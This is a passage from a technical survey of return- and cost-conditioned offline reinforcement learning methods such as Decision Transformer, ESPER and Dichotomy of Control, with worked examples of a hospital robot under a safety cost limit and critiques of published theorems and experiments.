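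The policy prefers the good path only when the requested return is more than H/2, where H is the number of steps in an episode, because the poor path cannot reach such a return. But the probability that a recorded episode has a return that high is at most 10^(−H/2). With 20 steps, it takes on the order of ten billion episodes to see one.

Methods based on dynamic programming, such as Q-learning, avoid this. They work out the value of a state from the reward for one step and the value of the next state, so they need examples of each good step but not of a whole good episode. Their theoretical guarantees have no 1/α term and do not require near-determinism, but they rely on less intuitive assumptions about which functions the network can represent. In practice, the methods are often unstable.

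### Good halves in different episodes

The same reliance on whole episodes prevents *stitching*, combining the good part of one episode with the good part of another. Suppose all deliveries pass a lift halfway. The morning robots spend no time in the zone before the lift and twelve seconds in it afterward. The evening robots do the reverse. A robot could avoid the zone entirely by driving like the morning robots up to the lift and like the evening robots after it. But every recorded delivery spends twelve seconds in the zone, so a request for zero matches none of them.

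The theorem still holds in this case, and a request for 12 comes true exactly. But because the method fails to stitch, some safe behaviour is out of reach even though all its parts are in the data, and the operator cannot obtain it by changing the requested value.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested stitching with a simulated point that moves around a wall. In an easy version, following the most common recorded movement for the first half led to places from which other episodes had reached the goal. A simple network that receives only the current state and the target did almost as well there as dynamic programming. Decision Transformer failed completely because it also receives the history, and no recorded episode with that history had gone on to reach the goal. When the researchers added distracting episodes that set off in another direction, the simple network failed too, because it had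 earlier succeeded by imitating the common behaviour, not by responding to the request.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, trace the problem to the countdown, because a consistent target ties the policy to a total that a single recorded episode achieved. They drop the countdown and instead request, at every step, the best return that any recorded episode obtained from the current state onwards. They prove that the ideal policy under this rule is never worse than one with consistent targets. Their finite-data bound keeps the N^(−1/4) rate and still has a coverage term in the denominator, so the best continuation must not be too rare in the data.

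Their experiments agree with that. In a simulated maze, the rule's results depended on a setting that controls how far its estimate of the best return reaches into the upper tail of recorded returns. When 10 per cent of episodes showed the way to the goal, a setting of 0.95 produced stitching and 0.85 did not. When only 1 per cent did, stitching required a setting of 0.99. On two medium-sized mazes for a simulated four-legged ant, average scores stayed below 1 out of 100 with or without the new rule.

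This repair does not carry over easily to a cost limit. The equivalent would be to request, at every step, the lowest cost on record from the current state. That might well make a robot safer, but it would no longer use the operator's ten-second limit.

### Experiments with return

To test the role of coverage, Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded 100 random walks of 400 steps, in which a point drifted towards the top right of a plane with the goal in the centre. They scored the same kind of movement under three reward schemes. A dense reward rose gradually towards the goal. A sparse reward was 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere. A "ring of fire" reward was also 1 inside the goal, but −1 in a ring around it.

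Conditioned policies did well with the dense reward, though not as well as the better of two dynamic programming methods. They did poorly with the sparse reward. With the ring of fire, they did not even reach a positive return, because a random walk that found the goal had usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so episodes with a positive total were very rare or absent. The ring resembles the hospital's restricted zone, except that the ring's penalty is part of the reward. An operator would want to request behaviour that passes through such an area quickly, but data from careless controllers seldom includes it.

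On D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, dynamic programming beat the conditioned policies on most of the tasks tested. The gap was widest in the ant mazes, where the recorded behaviour was highly random and a good policy had to stitch together parts of different trajectories. The dynamics of these tasks are deterministic, so chance in the environment did not cause the gap. Conditioning did better on a task in which a robotic hand handles a pen, with only 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations, and one dynamic programming method was very unstable there. The dynamic programming methods recovered when given 5,000 expert episodes for the same task.

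These scores measure how much return a policy earned, but give little evidence of whether it earned the return requested. The researchers tried several requests, such as 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the highest return, and reported the best result. An operator with a fixed cost limit cannot choose the request after seeing the results.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, compared requested and realised returns, averaging 30 episodes for each of many requests. Several Decision Transformer variants missed their targets by a wide margin, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, changing the request had almost no effect. HalfCheetah's dynamics are deterministic, so near-determinism, the theorem's hardest assumption to meet in a real hospital, is evidently not enough on its own to make a requested return come true. The theorem also assumes that the policy has learned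 the right response to every request, but a network can fit its training data quite well while largely ignoring the requested return if the recorded action can mostly be predicted from the state.

Yang and Zhang explain the mismatch with a bound adapted from the 2022 paper. In this bound, the error grows with the number of policies the network could represent. Their version omits ε and the coverage, the two quantities that the counterexamples depend on.

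### Requests for return and cost together

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the 2022 theorem to the pairs of return and cost that CDT takes as requests. Coverage α becomes the probability that a recorded episode has both the requested return and the requested cost. A deviation now includes an abnormal cost, and both targets have to count down consistently. The theorem then has one inequality for return, like the original, and one for cost:

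$$\kappa - J_C(\pi) \;\le\; K\,\varepsilon\Bigl(\frac1\alpha+2\Bigr)H^2 ,$$

where K is a constant. For return, requested minus realised is the right quantity to bound, because the danger is getting too little. For cost the danger is getting too much. The inequality limits how far the average cost can fall *below* the limit, which no safety officer worries about. A robot that was asked for ten seconds and spends 90 satisfies it easily, since 10 − 90 is negative.

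The accompanying discussion nevertheless presents the result as a bound on any mismatch, and the proof mostly justifies that. The proof is written out for return and then said to apply "analogously" to cost. It shows that the realised pair equals the requested one unless something has deviated, and that the difference is then limited in size, whether the realised value is too high or too low. One step is valid only if requested minus realised is never negative, but taking absolute values fixes this, and the proof does so immediately afterwards. The proof also reuses the loose sum over action sequences, which can be fixed as before.

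Two details change for cost. The constant K cannot be universal, as the theorem states, because the largest possible error depends on the highest cost of a single step, c_max. And the useful inequality has its left side reversed:

$$J_C(\pi) - \kappa \;\le\; c_{\max}\,\varepsilon\Bigl(\frac1\alpha+1\Bigr)H^2 .$$

The bound on single episodes also carries over, so the probability of missing the requested pair is at most εH(1/α + 1).

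The guarantee weakens as α, the coverage of the requested values, gets smaller. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recorded deliveries had a cost of exactly 10, and that ten of those also had a return of 80. The coverage of the pair is 0.01. With 100 steps, at most one second of cost per step and an ε of 0.00001, the average overshoot could be as high as 10.1 seconds, slightly more than the limit. If the operator requests only the cost, the coverage is 0.1 and the average overshoot is at most 1.1 seconds. Adding the return target thus makes the guarantee on cost about nine times weaker, and a more ambitious target would weaken it further, because few careful deliveries are also very fast. These are worst cases, and a real robot may do much better. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes that requesting a high return with a low cost is unreliable when the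 data contain few episodes with both.

The theorem does not apply to the pairs that CDT's relabelling adds to the data, because no recorded episode achieved them and their coverage is therefore zero.

### When no two returns are equal

Coverage as defined so far requires an exact match. This works for a cost counted in whole seconds, but the reward for progress is a real number, so the probability that a recorded delivery has a return of exactly 80 is normally zero. The coverage of any pair that includes that return is then also zero, and neither theorem guarantees anything. Slight noise in the reward causes a similar problem for near-determinism, because if no reward ever equals its normal value exactly, every step counts as a deviation and ε is 1.

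The obvious remedy is to use bins, so that the operator asks for a return between 75 and 85, for example, and the countdown lowers both ends of the range by each reward received. The proof still works because it depends only on whether an episode hits the target, and the target can also be a range. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use the same argument in an appendix for a method that imitates all episodes with returns above a cut-off.

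Wider bins give better coverage but specify the outcome less precisely. Suppose that 1,000 deliveries have returns and costs spread evenly between 0 and 100. Bins ten units wide divide the plane into 100 cells with about ten deliveries each, a coverage of 0.01. Bins one unit wide make 10,000 cells, most of them empty. The operator has to place the upper edge of the cost bin at the limit, because an episode anywhere in the bin counts as a success. A trained network interpolates between nearby requests instead of using explicit bins. Nobody chose the range over which it interpolates, and that range is hard to measure.

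Wachi and colleagues avoid bins by using probability densities, and in 2025 they had already proved a bound for return and cost together that works in both directions. In its simplest form, without small noise in the rewards, it is

$$\bigl|\,\text{realised average} - \text{requested}\,\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\bar C\,H^2\,\varepsilon}{\eta}$$

for return and cost alike. Here η is the density of the requested pair at the start of an episode, and C̄ is the highest density of that pair from any point during an episode, or 1 if that is larger. A fuller version tolerates small noise in every reward and cost, at the price of extra terms. Wachi and colleagues describe their result as complementary to the 2022 theorem, since theirs needs a finite density and the older one needs exact matches with a positive probability.

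The densities do not make the requirement easier to meet. If returns and costs are spread evenly over a square of 100 by 100, η is 0.0001 everywhere. Guaranteeing an average cost within one second of the request over 100 steps would then require an ε of at most 0.000000005, or one deviation in 200 million steps. At one step per second, that is one deviation in more than six years of driving.

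## Why does conditioning on an outcome mistake luck for control?

Chance can make the realised cost differ from the requested one, and the near-determinism bound limits the difference. Chance can also make a stricter request produce a higher cost. Suppose the hospital robot has two roads to the same door. The detour always puts it in the restricted zone for 2 seconds. The shortcut avoids the zone when the corridor is clear, which is 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise a trolley traps the robot in the zone for 20 seconds. The shortcut therefore costs 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 seconds on average, twice as much as the detour. The robot cannot see the trolley when it chooses a road. The old controllers made 1,000 deliveries, half by each road.

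| Road | Deliveries | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 20 | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 500 | 400 | 0 | 100 | 4 |

If the robot is asked for 2 seconds in the zone, it takes the detour and gets that result, because only detours in the data match the request. If it is given the stricter request of 0 seconds, it takes the shortcut every time, because all 400 matching deliveries used the shortcut. It then averages 4 seconds in the zone, spending 20 seconds there on one delivery in five. A request for 20 seconds also matches only shortcuts, so the strictest and loosest requests in the data produce the same policy.

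Adding a requested return does not remove the problem. If the shortcut is also quicker, the 400 lucky deliveries have the highest returns as well as the lowest costs, so they look like the best driving in the dataset.

More data would not help either. By Bayes' rule, the probability of taking the shortcut when asked for 0 is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1. A million deliveries in the same proportions would only let the network estimate this wrong answer more accurately. A different mix of data would not help much. If the old controllers had taken the shortcut once in 100 deliveries, the network would still choose it every time it was asked for 0, because the detour never results in 0.

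The dataset already contains the information the robot needs. The average cost of all 500 shortcuts is 4, which is high enough to make the detour the better choice. But the training program labels the 100 trapped deliveries "20", so they don't affect what the robot does when the request is 0.

One could object that the robot did what the operator asked. If the aim is to have as many deliveries as possible with a cost of exactly 0, the shortcut is the right choice, since it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the detour never does. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) makes this point in general, and traces the failures that others call counting on luck to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the objective used to judge the policy. For a single choice, the effect is easy to calculate. Let q(a) be the probability that action a leads to the requested outcome, and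 q̄ its average under the old policy. The conditioned policy then obtains the outcome with probability

$$\sum_a \beta(a)\,\frac{q(a)}{\bar q}\,q(a) \;=\; \bar q + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\bar q},$$

which is never less than q̄. Here it rises from 0.4 to 0.8, while the average cost rises from 3 to 4. Conditioning improved the quantity in the request and worsened the quantity that the safety limit is about.

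*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* finds that when the criterion and the objective agree, conditioning improves the policy conservatively, and can stay too close to the old policy when actions have little influence on success. The two agree in the previous section's two-corridor example, where conditioning raises clean deliveries from 2 per cent to 50 per cent, although 99 per cent is possible. An exact cost is a poor criterion for a limit, so the next section examines whether "at most this cost" is a better one.

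### The gambling task and a theorem about luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrated the problem with a one-step gambling task. There are three actions. The safe one always earns 1. One gamble earns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5, and the other averages −5. The data come from a policy that picks among the three at random. Of the episodes that earned exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the first gamble, so a policy asked for 1 earns on average

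$$\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17 .$$

With 100,000 recorded steps, Decision Transformer reached a best average of −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs. This result is consistent with the calculation. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a dynamic programming method that gives low ratings to unfamiliar actions, earned the full 1.0 from the same data.

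Paster and colleagues then asked which goals a conditioned policy can reach reliably. They call a goal z "consistently achievable" if the policy obtains it in every episode when asked for it, which is stricter than obtaining it on average. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy that sees the whole history of the episode. Writing I(τ) for the outcome that episode τ had, the condition is

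$$P_\beta(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) \;=\; P_\beta(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\ I(\tau)=z).$$

The condition is that learning an episode went on to meet the goal must not change the odds of the next state. It fails for a requested cost of 0, because the corridor is clear with probability 0.8 after the robot chooses the shortcut, but it was clear every time among recorded shortcuts that cost 0. The condition holds for a requested cost of 2, because nothing on the detour depends on chance.

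The proof compares two ways of producing an episode. When the policy acts, the probability of an episode is

$$P_{\pi_z}(\tau \mid s_0) = \prod_t \pi_z(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where h_t is the history up to and including state s_t. The policy supplies the first factor, which by assumption is how often the action occurred at that point in recorded episodes that met the goal. The environment supplies the second. If the condition holds, the second factor also equals its frequency in the successful episodes. The whole product is then the probability of drawing that episode from the recorded successes, all of which met the goal. If the condition fails, the actions still come from the successes, but the next states come from the real corridor, trolleys included.

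The theorem also says that the condition is *necessary*, which is wrong as stated. The proof asserts this in a single unsupported step, and a small example contradicts it. Suppose chance sends the robot to the north or south lift with equal probability. Outside each lift, one door avoids the zone and one does not. The old controllers took the zone-free door 90 per cent of the time at the north lift and 10 per cent at the south lift. Of the recorded deliveries that cost 0, 90 per cent used the north lift, so knowing the outcome changes the odds of which lift the robot used. Yet a robot asked for 0 takes the zone-free door at either lift and succeeds every time. A goal is reliable if no chance event along the way, such as the trolley, puts it out of reach.

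The stronger condition is still useful because forecasts from the records are accurate when it holds. Suppose deliveries take 60 seconds by the north lift and 100 by the south lift. The recorded zero-cost deliveries average 64 seconds, but the robot will average 80. The two averages would be equal if the outcome carried no information about the lifts.

### Two games of chance and skill

Paster and colleagues also built larger tests in which a learner can succeed by luck instead of skill. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20 per cent chance of failing to place a tile in the rightmost column when it should. The learner moves first and can force a win by playing perfectly. It can also try to stack four tiles in the rightmost column, which works only if the opponent fails to block them. Half the recorded games come from a near-perfect player and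 half from one that plays only in the rightmost column. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

The paper gives conflicting results for the return-conditioned policy. The text says it could not average more than 0.2, which means winning 60 per cent of games, but the main results table lists 0.80, or about 90 per cent. An appendix lists 0.24 for a simpler network without a transformer, so the text may describe that network. A rough calculation fits the higher figure better. If the careful player always won and the gambler won one game in five, one-sixth of the wins would be gambles, and a policy that copied wins in that proportion would average about 0.73. The estimate would be lower if the careful player sometimes lost. CQL scored 0.61, so it did worse than Decision Transformer if the 0.80 figure is right and much better if the 0.2 figure is. On either figure, the policy conditioned on a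 win still lost some games, although a certain win was available.

The other game is a shortened version of 2048, in which equal tiles merge into one of twice the value and a new tile appears in a random place after each move. The player scores 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. Trained on 5 million recorded moves by an expert and a random player, Decision Transformer, the return-conditioned policy, won 57 per cent of games and CQL won 70 per cent. Decision Transformer did no better with all of the data than with 5 per cent of it, so a shortage of examples does not explain its weakness.

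### Labelling behaviour instead of outcomes

Paster and colleagues propose fixing this by labelling each episode with the average outcome of all episodes with the same behaviour, instead of its own outcome. Applied to cost, this would label every detour 2 and every shortcut 4, including the 400 shortcuts with a cost of 0. A request for 2 would then select the detour, and a request for 4 would select the shortcut. No episode would have the label 0, so the operator could discover before the robot moved that no behaviour in the data has an average cost of 0. The network would still output some action if the operator entered 0 anyway.

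Grouping deliveries by road is easy when there are two named roads. The ESPER method has to find the groups in raw recordings, which it does in three phases.

The first phase is adversarial clustering. A network reads each recorded episode and assigns it to a group I. Two further networks receive that group as an input. One predicts the recorded actions, and the other predicts the next state from the history and the action. The clustering network minimises

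$$\mathbb E\bigl[-\beta_{\text{act}}\log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) \;+\; \beta_{\text{adv}}\log p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,I)\bigr],$$

where the two β's are weights. The first term favours groups that help to predict what the controller did. The second penalises groups that help to predict what the environment did. A group for "shortcut, corridor clear" would give away the absence of the trolley, so it raises the loss, while a group for "shortcut" does not. Putting every episode into one group would also satisfy the second term, and the first term prevents that. The state predictor meanwhile trains to predict as well as it can, which is what makes the process adversarial.

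In the second phase, another network learns the average return of each group. The third phase trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy using these averages instead of the recorded returns. The operator still enters a number, but it now refers to an expected return.

ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048. It also responded to requests better than the return-conditioned policy did. Its win rate in 2048 closely followed the requested rate, from 30 to 80 per cent, and in Connect Four it could win or lose on request. Paster and colleagues also trained several versions on the gambling task with different settings, and found that the ones whose groups made the next state easier to predict earned less. An engineer can use this as a warning sign without running trials on the robot, provided that the state predictor is good.

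A deterministic environment has no luck to remove, so ESPER should put each episode in its own group and behave like Decision Transformer. Their results were roughly comparable across nine simulated locomotion datasets, but differed on some. ESPER scored 67 to Decision Transformer's 43 on one dataset for a running robot, and 50 to its 62 on one for a hopping robot.

### Dichotomy of Control

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object that an average return can hide differences in behaviour. Two groups that behave quite differently get the same label if their average returns match, and a policy trained on that label blends them. The same would happen with cost. A road whose cost is always 10 and one whose cost is 0 or 20 with equal probability would both be labelled 10.

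Their method gives the policy a learned code z instead of a return. The code summarises the rest of the recorded episode, and the policy trains to predict the recorded actions from it, subject to

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 .$$

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If z is the recorded cost, then once the robot has chosen the shortcut, z reveals whether the trolley was there, which is 0.72 bits of information. If z is only the choice of road, it reveals nothing more about the trolley. The constraint therefore allows z to record the choice of road but not the cost. z may contain any amount of information about the controller's own later choices.

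An older approach limits how much information about the future the code can hold. Yang and colleagues argue that this does not work, because a tight limit also removes information about actions, while a loose one still admits information about luck.

At run time the program samples many codes, estimates the average return V(z) for each and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. The operator does not enter a target. A natural extension to safety limits would be to learn each code's average cost too, and to choose the code with the highest average return among those whose average cost is at most κ. The limit would then filter behaviours rather than past outcomes. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

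Their main theorem guarantees that V(z) equals the average return the policy actually obtains from z, for every code z that occurs in the data. It requires the constraint to hold exactly, the networks to make no errors, and rewards and transitions to have the same probabilities in the data as in the environment. The proof resembles the one above. If z carries no information about luck, the recorded episodes with code z have the same distribution as the episodes the policy produces from z, so their average returns are equal.

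This intermediate result is more useful for safety than the theorem. If the distributions are equal, the share of episodes above any cost limit is also equal, as long as the constraint also covers cost. In principle, an engineer could therefore use the records for each code to find the share of episodes that stay within the limit.

That only works for a policy that remembers the whole episode. For policies that see only the current state, Yang and colleagues prove a second theorem, which covers only the average. They also found a counterexample to the first version of Paster and colleagues' theorem, which had allowed such policies. In it, a robot chooses between A and B twice, and all four combinations are equally common in the data. AB and BA form one group, and AA and BB form the other. A policy that cannot remember its first choice makes each choice at random, so half of its episodes end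 up in the wrong group. Paster and colleagues corrected their theorem in response.

Suppose that A costs 0 and B costs 10 in this counterexample. Every recorded episode in the group of AB and BA then costs exactly 10. The forgetful policy also averages 10, as the second theorem guarantees, but a quarter of its episodes cost 20, even though the environment has no randomness.

The experiments replace the exact constraint with a penalty. The simplest one recast the two-corridor problem as a choice between two slot machines. The better machine pays out with probability 1 − p, but the old policy played it only with probability p. Yang and colleagues varied p from 0.1 to 0.5 and gave each method 1,000 samples. The return-conditioned policy chose each machine half the time at every setting, so at p = 0.1 it won 50 per cent of the time when 90 per cent was possible. Dichotomy of Control was close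 to optimal throughout.

Another experiment used FrozenLake, a small grid on which a move often slips sideways. When the controller that generated the training data took random actions 30 per cent of the time, Dichotomy of Control and Decision Transformer did about equally well. At 70 per cent, Decision Transformer was little better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. On simulated robots with random disturbances to their motors, Dichotomy of Control generally beat Decision Transformer, with the largest margins on harder tasks such as the humanoid.

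### What averaging leaves out

Both methods must learn which events are luck, and they can get this wrong. Paster and colleagues warn that the clustering may fail where a network cannot predict the environment reasonably well. In a hospital, for example, if the state predictor never learns how trolleys behave, a "corridor clear" group does not improve its predictions, so training does not discourage the clustering from forming that group. Adversarial training is also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Many different groupings can fit the same data, so performance can vary between runs. The mutual information constraint also depends on a network, which may fail to detect a leak.

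Rare events are a problem even for perfect networks. Suppose the shortcut now causes no delay on 999 deliveries out of 1,000, but on the other the robot gets stuck for 4,000 seconds. The true average is still 4 seconds. But with 500 recorded shortcuts, there is a 61 per cent chance that none includes the accident. The average for the group is then 0, and a request for 0 selects the shortcut just as it did before. More data does help in this case, since with 3,000 recorded shortcuts the chance of missing the accident falls to 5 per cent.

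Even if the average of 4 is correct, it is within the limit of 5, so the operator would see no sign of the hour-long accident. Tetteh and Fleming tested conventionally trained policies on three simulated navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

The groups could be labelled differently, such as by the average cost of their worst tenth of episodes, so that the operator's request referred to bad episodes. This would help only if some group in the data had both an acceptable tail and a useful return. If none did, the operator could see that from the labels, but relabelling would not create the missing behaviour. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of training on a navigation task with many hazards, including two that penalised the worst episodes directly. In each case the return collapsed before the tail came within the limit.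 On simulated running and hopping, where safe episodes were frequent and earned high returns, several methods controlled the tail without losing much return.

### Newer tests

The problem persists in newer versions of Decision Transformer. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) lists failure in highly random environments as one of the method's two major issues, along with difficulty stitching trajectories together.

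*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) tested it in a simulated mobile phone network. Three base stations serve five users, and the policy raises or lowers the signal strength that a user needs to connect to each station. The randomness comes from the users' movements, which affect later states, and from fading, a variation in signal strength that affects only the reward. The training data were 500 episodes from an expert policy and 500 from a mediocre one. The paper compared Decision Transformer, CQL and a critic-guided Decision Transformer, which adds a learned estimate of each action's expected return to the training loss. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

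| Setting | Decision Transformer | Critic-guided version | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited movement | 95.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| Wide movement | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Wide movement, half the expert episodes | 59.9 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Wide movement and fading | 47.7 | 80.4 | 94.0 |

Each score is an average over 30 episodes. With wide movement, the standard deviation between episodes is around 50 or more, so the standard error is roughly 10 points, and the differences in the second row could easily be chance. In the last row, the 46-point gap between Decision Transformer and CQL is nearly three times its standard error, which makes it fairly good evidence of a real difference, but the 14-point gap between CQL and the critic-guided version is too small to be good evidence.

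Removing half of both kinds of episode lowered Decision Transformer's score to 73.2, a smaller drop than removing half of the expert episodes alone. The difference is within the noise, but Bayes' rule predicts it. Removing only expert episodes means that lucky mediocre ones make up a larger share of the high-return episodes. Helson and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

In a simulated moon landing, adding a random wind lowered Decision Transformer's score from 90.4 to 83.5, while the critic-guided version's score hardly changed, from 91.7 to 91.6. Using an expected return seems to help, as in ESPER, because it averages over good and bad luck.

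For driving, *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) had already proposed a different remedy. Its method estimates where the future becomes hard to predict, for example on the approach to a traffic light, splits the recorded episodes at those points, and conditions on returns that stop there. The method performed well in a driving simulator. Applying it to a cost limit would need more care, because a cost label that stops before the trolley appears omits the cost that makes the shortcut dangerous.

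All of these tests asked the policy for a return. Tests with a requested cost have so far used standard benchmarks that do not vary the amount of chance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) do recognise the problem of rare "lucky" transitions with high reward and low cost. Their method, *GAS*, takes both a return and a cost as inputs and uses expectile regression, a kind of average that gives more weight to results on one side, instead of looking for the single best recorded outcome.

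This reduces the effect of a freak episode, but the lucky shortcuts are not rare. Suppose the lucky deliveries also earn more, and that results above the estimated return get a weight of 0.9 and those below it get 0.1. For a robot at the entrance to the shortcut, the estimated cost is then about half a second, while the true average is 4 seconds. Nobody appears to have measured how large this error is in a trained cost-conditioned policy. But Bayes' rule applies to a requested cost just as it does to a requested return, so there is no reason to expect cost to be exempt.

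### When the old controller knew more than the robot

In the two-road example, averaging all the shortcuts gives the right answer, but this fails if the old controllers had information that the recordings lack. Suppose a dispatcher told them by radio whether a trolley was in the way, and they took the shortcut only when it was clear. Every recorded shortcut then has a cost of 0. A robot that requests a cost of 0 but has no radio will take the shortcut every time, even when a trolley is in the way, and its cost will average 4 seconds.

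*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone who records only the choices and results sees each box opened half the time, always with a prize inside. A model trained on those records picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, when the true probability is one half. The paper calls this a delusion, because the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, when only the expert's choice depended on the location.

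The correct calculation treats the model's action as an intervention, which can affect what happens next but is not evidence about what was already true. Ortega and colleagues note that conditioning on a requested goal or return causes the same error. Asking for a prize does not make the prize more likely to be in the box the model opens, and asking for a cost of 0 does not make the corridor more likely to be clear.

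ESPER and Dichotomy of Control cannot correct this. The average cost of the recorded shortcuts is 0, and the group label contains no information about the trolley, because the shortcut was always clear in the records. The guarantee for Dichotomy of Control assumes that events have the same probabilities in the data as in the environment, which is false here. A cost estimate from dynamic programming on the same records would be wrong in the same way. Ortega and colleagues point out that the error shrinks when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact, so it would help to record the dispatcher's messages and give them to the robot. If the robot has no radio, it needs some recorded deliveries in which the choice of road did not depend on the messages.

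## Is it safer to ask for "at most this cost" than for an exact cost?

A cost limit is an upper bound, so an operator who enters 10 would also be happy with 3. Liu and colleagues describe CDT's cost input as a maximum, but CDT learns mostly from exact costs. The alternative is to label each episode by whether it stayed within the limit and imitate the ones that did.

The two requests can produce very different robots. Suppose the hospital robot always spends 1 second in the restricted zone when it takes the service corridor, but when it takes the lobby it spends 10 seconds there half the time and 30 seconds otherwise. The old controllers used each route equally often, so they broke a ten-second limit on 25 per cent of deliveries. Only lobby deliveries have a cost of exactly 10, so a robot asked for exactly 10 always takes the lobby and breaks the limit half the time. A robot that imitates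 every delivery with a cost of *at most* 10 has two corridor deliveries to copy for each lobby delivery, so it takes the lobby a third of the time. It breaks the limit on 17 per cent of deliveries and averages 7.3 seconds in the zone, down from the old controllers' 10.5.

### Why imitating successes does not make them rarer

The improvement in this example is general. Daniel Russo proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that, for any yes-or-no criterion, a policy that exactly imitates the episodes that met the criterion is at least as likely to meet it as the policy that produced those episodes, even where chance plays a large part.

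Let q(s, a) be the probability that an episode meets the criterion if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the old policy β. Let q̄(s) be the average of q(s, a) over actions drawn from β(· | s). By Bayes' rule, as before, the imitating policy takes action a with probability β(a | s) q(s, a)/q̄(s).

The *action-influence* at a state is the squared relative spread of the success rates across actions:

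$$I(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\beta}\,[q(s,a)]}{\bar q(s)^2} .$$

The action-influence I(s) is zero if the old policy always takes the same action, or if all its actions are equally likely to succeed. If the robot makes one decision with the new policy and the rest with the old one, its chance of success goes from q̄(s) to q̄(s)(1 + I(s)), by the single-choice formula from the previous section. The corridor and the lobby have success rates of 1 and 0.5, so the action-influence is 1/9 and compliance rises from 75 to 83 per cent.

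In longer episodes, letting the new policy make the first decision cannot reduce the chance of success from any state. Letting it also make the second cannot reduce that chance, because the same argument applies from whatever state the robot has reached by then. Repeating this for every remaining decision in the episode proves the theorem.

The equality between gain and action-influence holds for the *first-order* gain, which adds up the improvement at every decision but counts each state as often as the old policy visited it, even though the new policy may visit different states. The first-order gain divided by the old success rate equals the sum of I(s) over all states, weighted by how often the successful episodes visited each one. If there is only one decision, the first-order gain is the whole gain.

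Russo shows that both quantities also equal the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much the new policy differs from the old one. An engineer can calculate it from the two policies' action probabilities on recorded successes, without running the robot. A small divergence means that imitating successes has barely improved the policy.

All this assumes that the imitation is exact and that the state contains everything the old controllers based their choices on. For a mixture of controllers, the state may need to include the whole history. If a trained network's loss per episode is Δ above the minimum, its success rate can differ from the ideal policy's by up to √(MΔ/2), where M is the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits a state more often than the recorded successes did. (The paper's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof uses it correctly.) In a deterministic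 environment, M is 1.

### "At most 2" on the two roads

In the previous section's example, the old controllers split their deliveries equally between a detour that always costs 2 seconds and a shortcut that costs 0 seconds four times in five and 20 seconds otherwise. Here is what the ideal policy does for four requests.

| Request | Share of detours | Chance of meeting the request, old → new | Action-influence | Average cost |
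|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 100% | 50% → 100% | 1 | 2 |
| At most 2 | 56% | 90% → 91.1% | 0.012 | 2.89 |
| At most 0 | 0% | 40% → 80% | 1 | 4 |
| At most 20 | 50% | 100% → 100% | 0 | 3 |

For "at most 2", all 500 detours and 400 of the 500 shortcuts count as successes, so the robot still takes the shortcut on four deliveries in nine. Violations fall from 10 per cent to 8.9 per cent, although a robot that always took the detour would have none. The average cost falls to 2.89, still over the limit. Asking for exactly 2 does better here only because the safe road happens to be the only one that ever costs exactly 2.

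The improvement is small enough that ordinary training error could cancel it. With M equal to 1, the bound allows an excess loss of only 0.00025 to erase the whole gain of 1.1 percentage points.

Repeating the procedure would help. If the hospital recorded new deliveries with the improved robot and conditioned on success again, the odds in favour of the detour would grow by a factor of 1.25 each time. Violations would fall below 5 per cent after five rounds in total and below 1 per cent after 14. But the hospital would have to run a robot that still breaks the limit, and avoiding such trials is the main reason to use offline data. Russo also warns that repeated conditioning could stall, because nothing makes the policy keep exploring.

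The average stays high because a yes-or-no label ignores the size of a violation. If the trolley trapped the robot for 200 seconds instead of 20, the labels and the policy would be the same, but the average cost would rise to about 19 seconds. Of the three meanings of trust, the theorem addresses per-episode compliance, and it does not limit the average cost.

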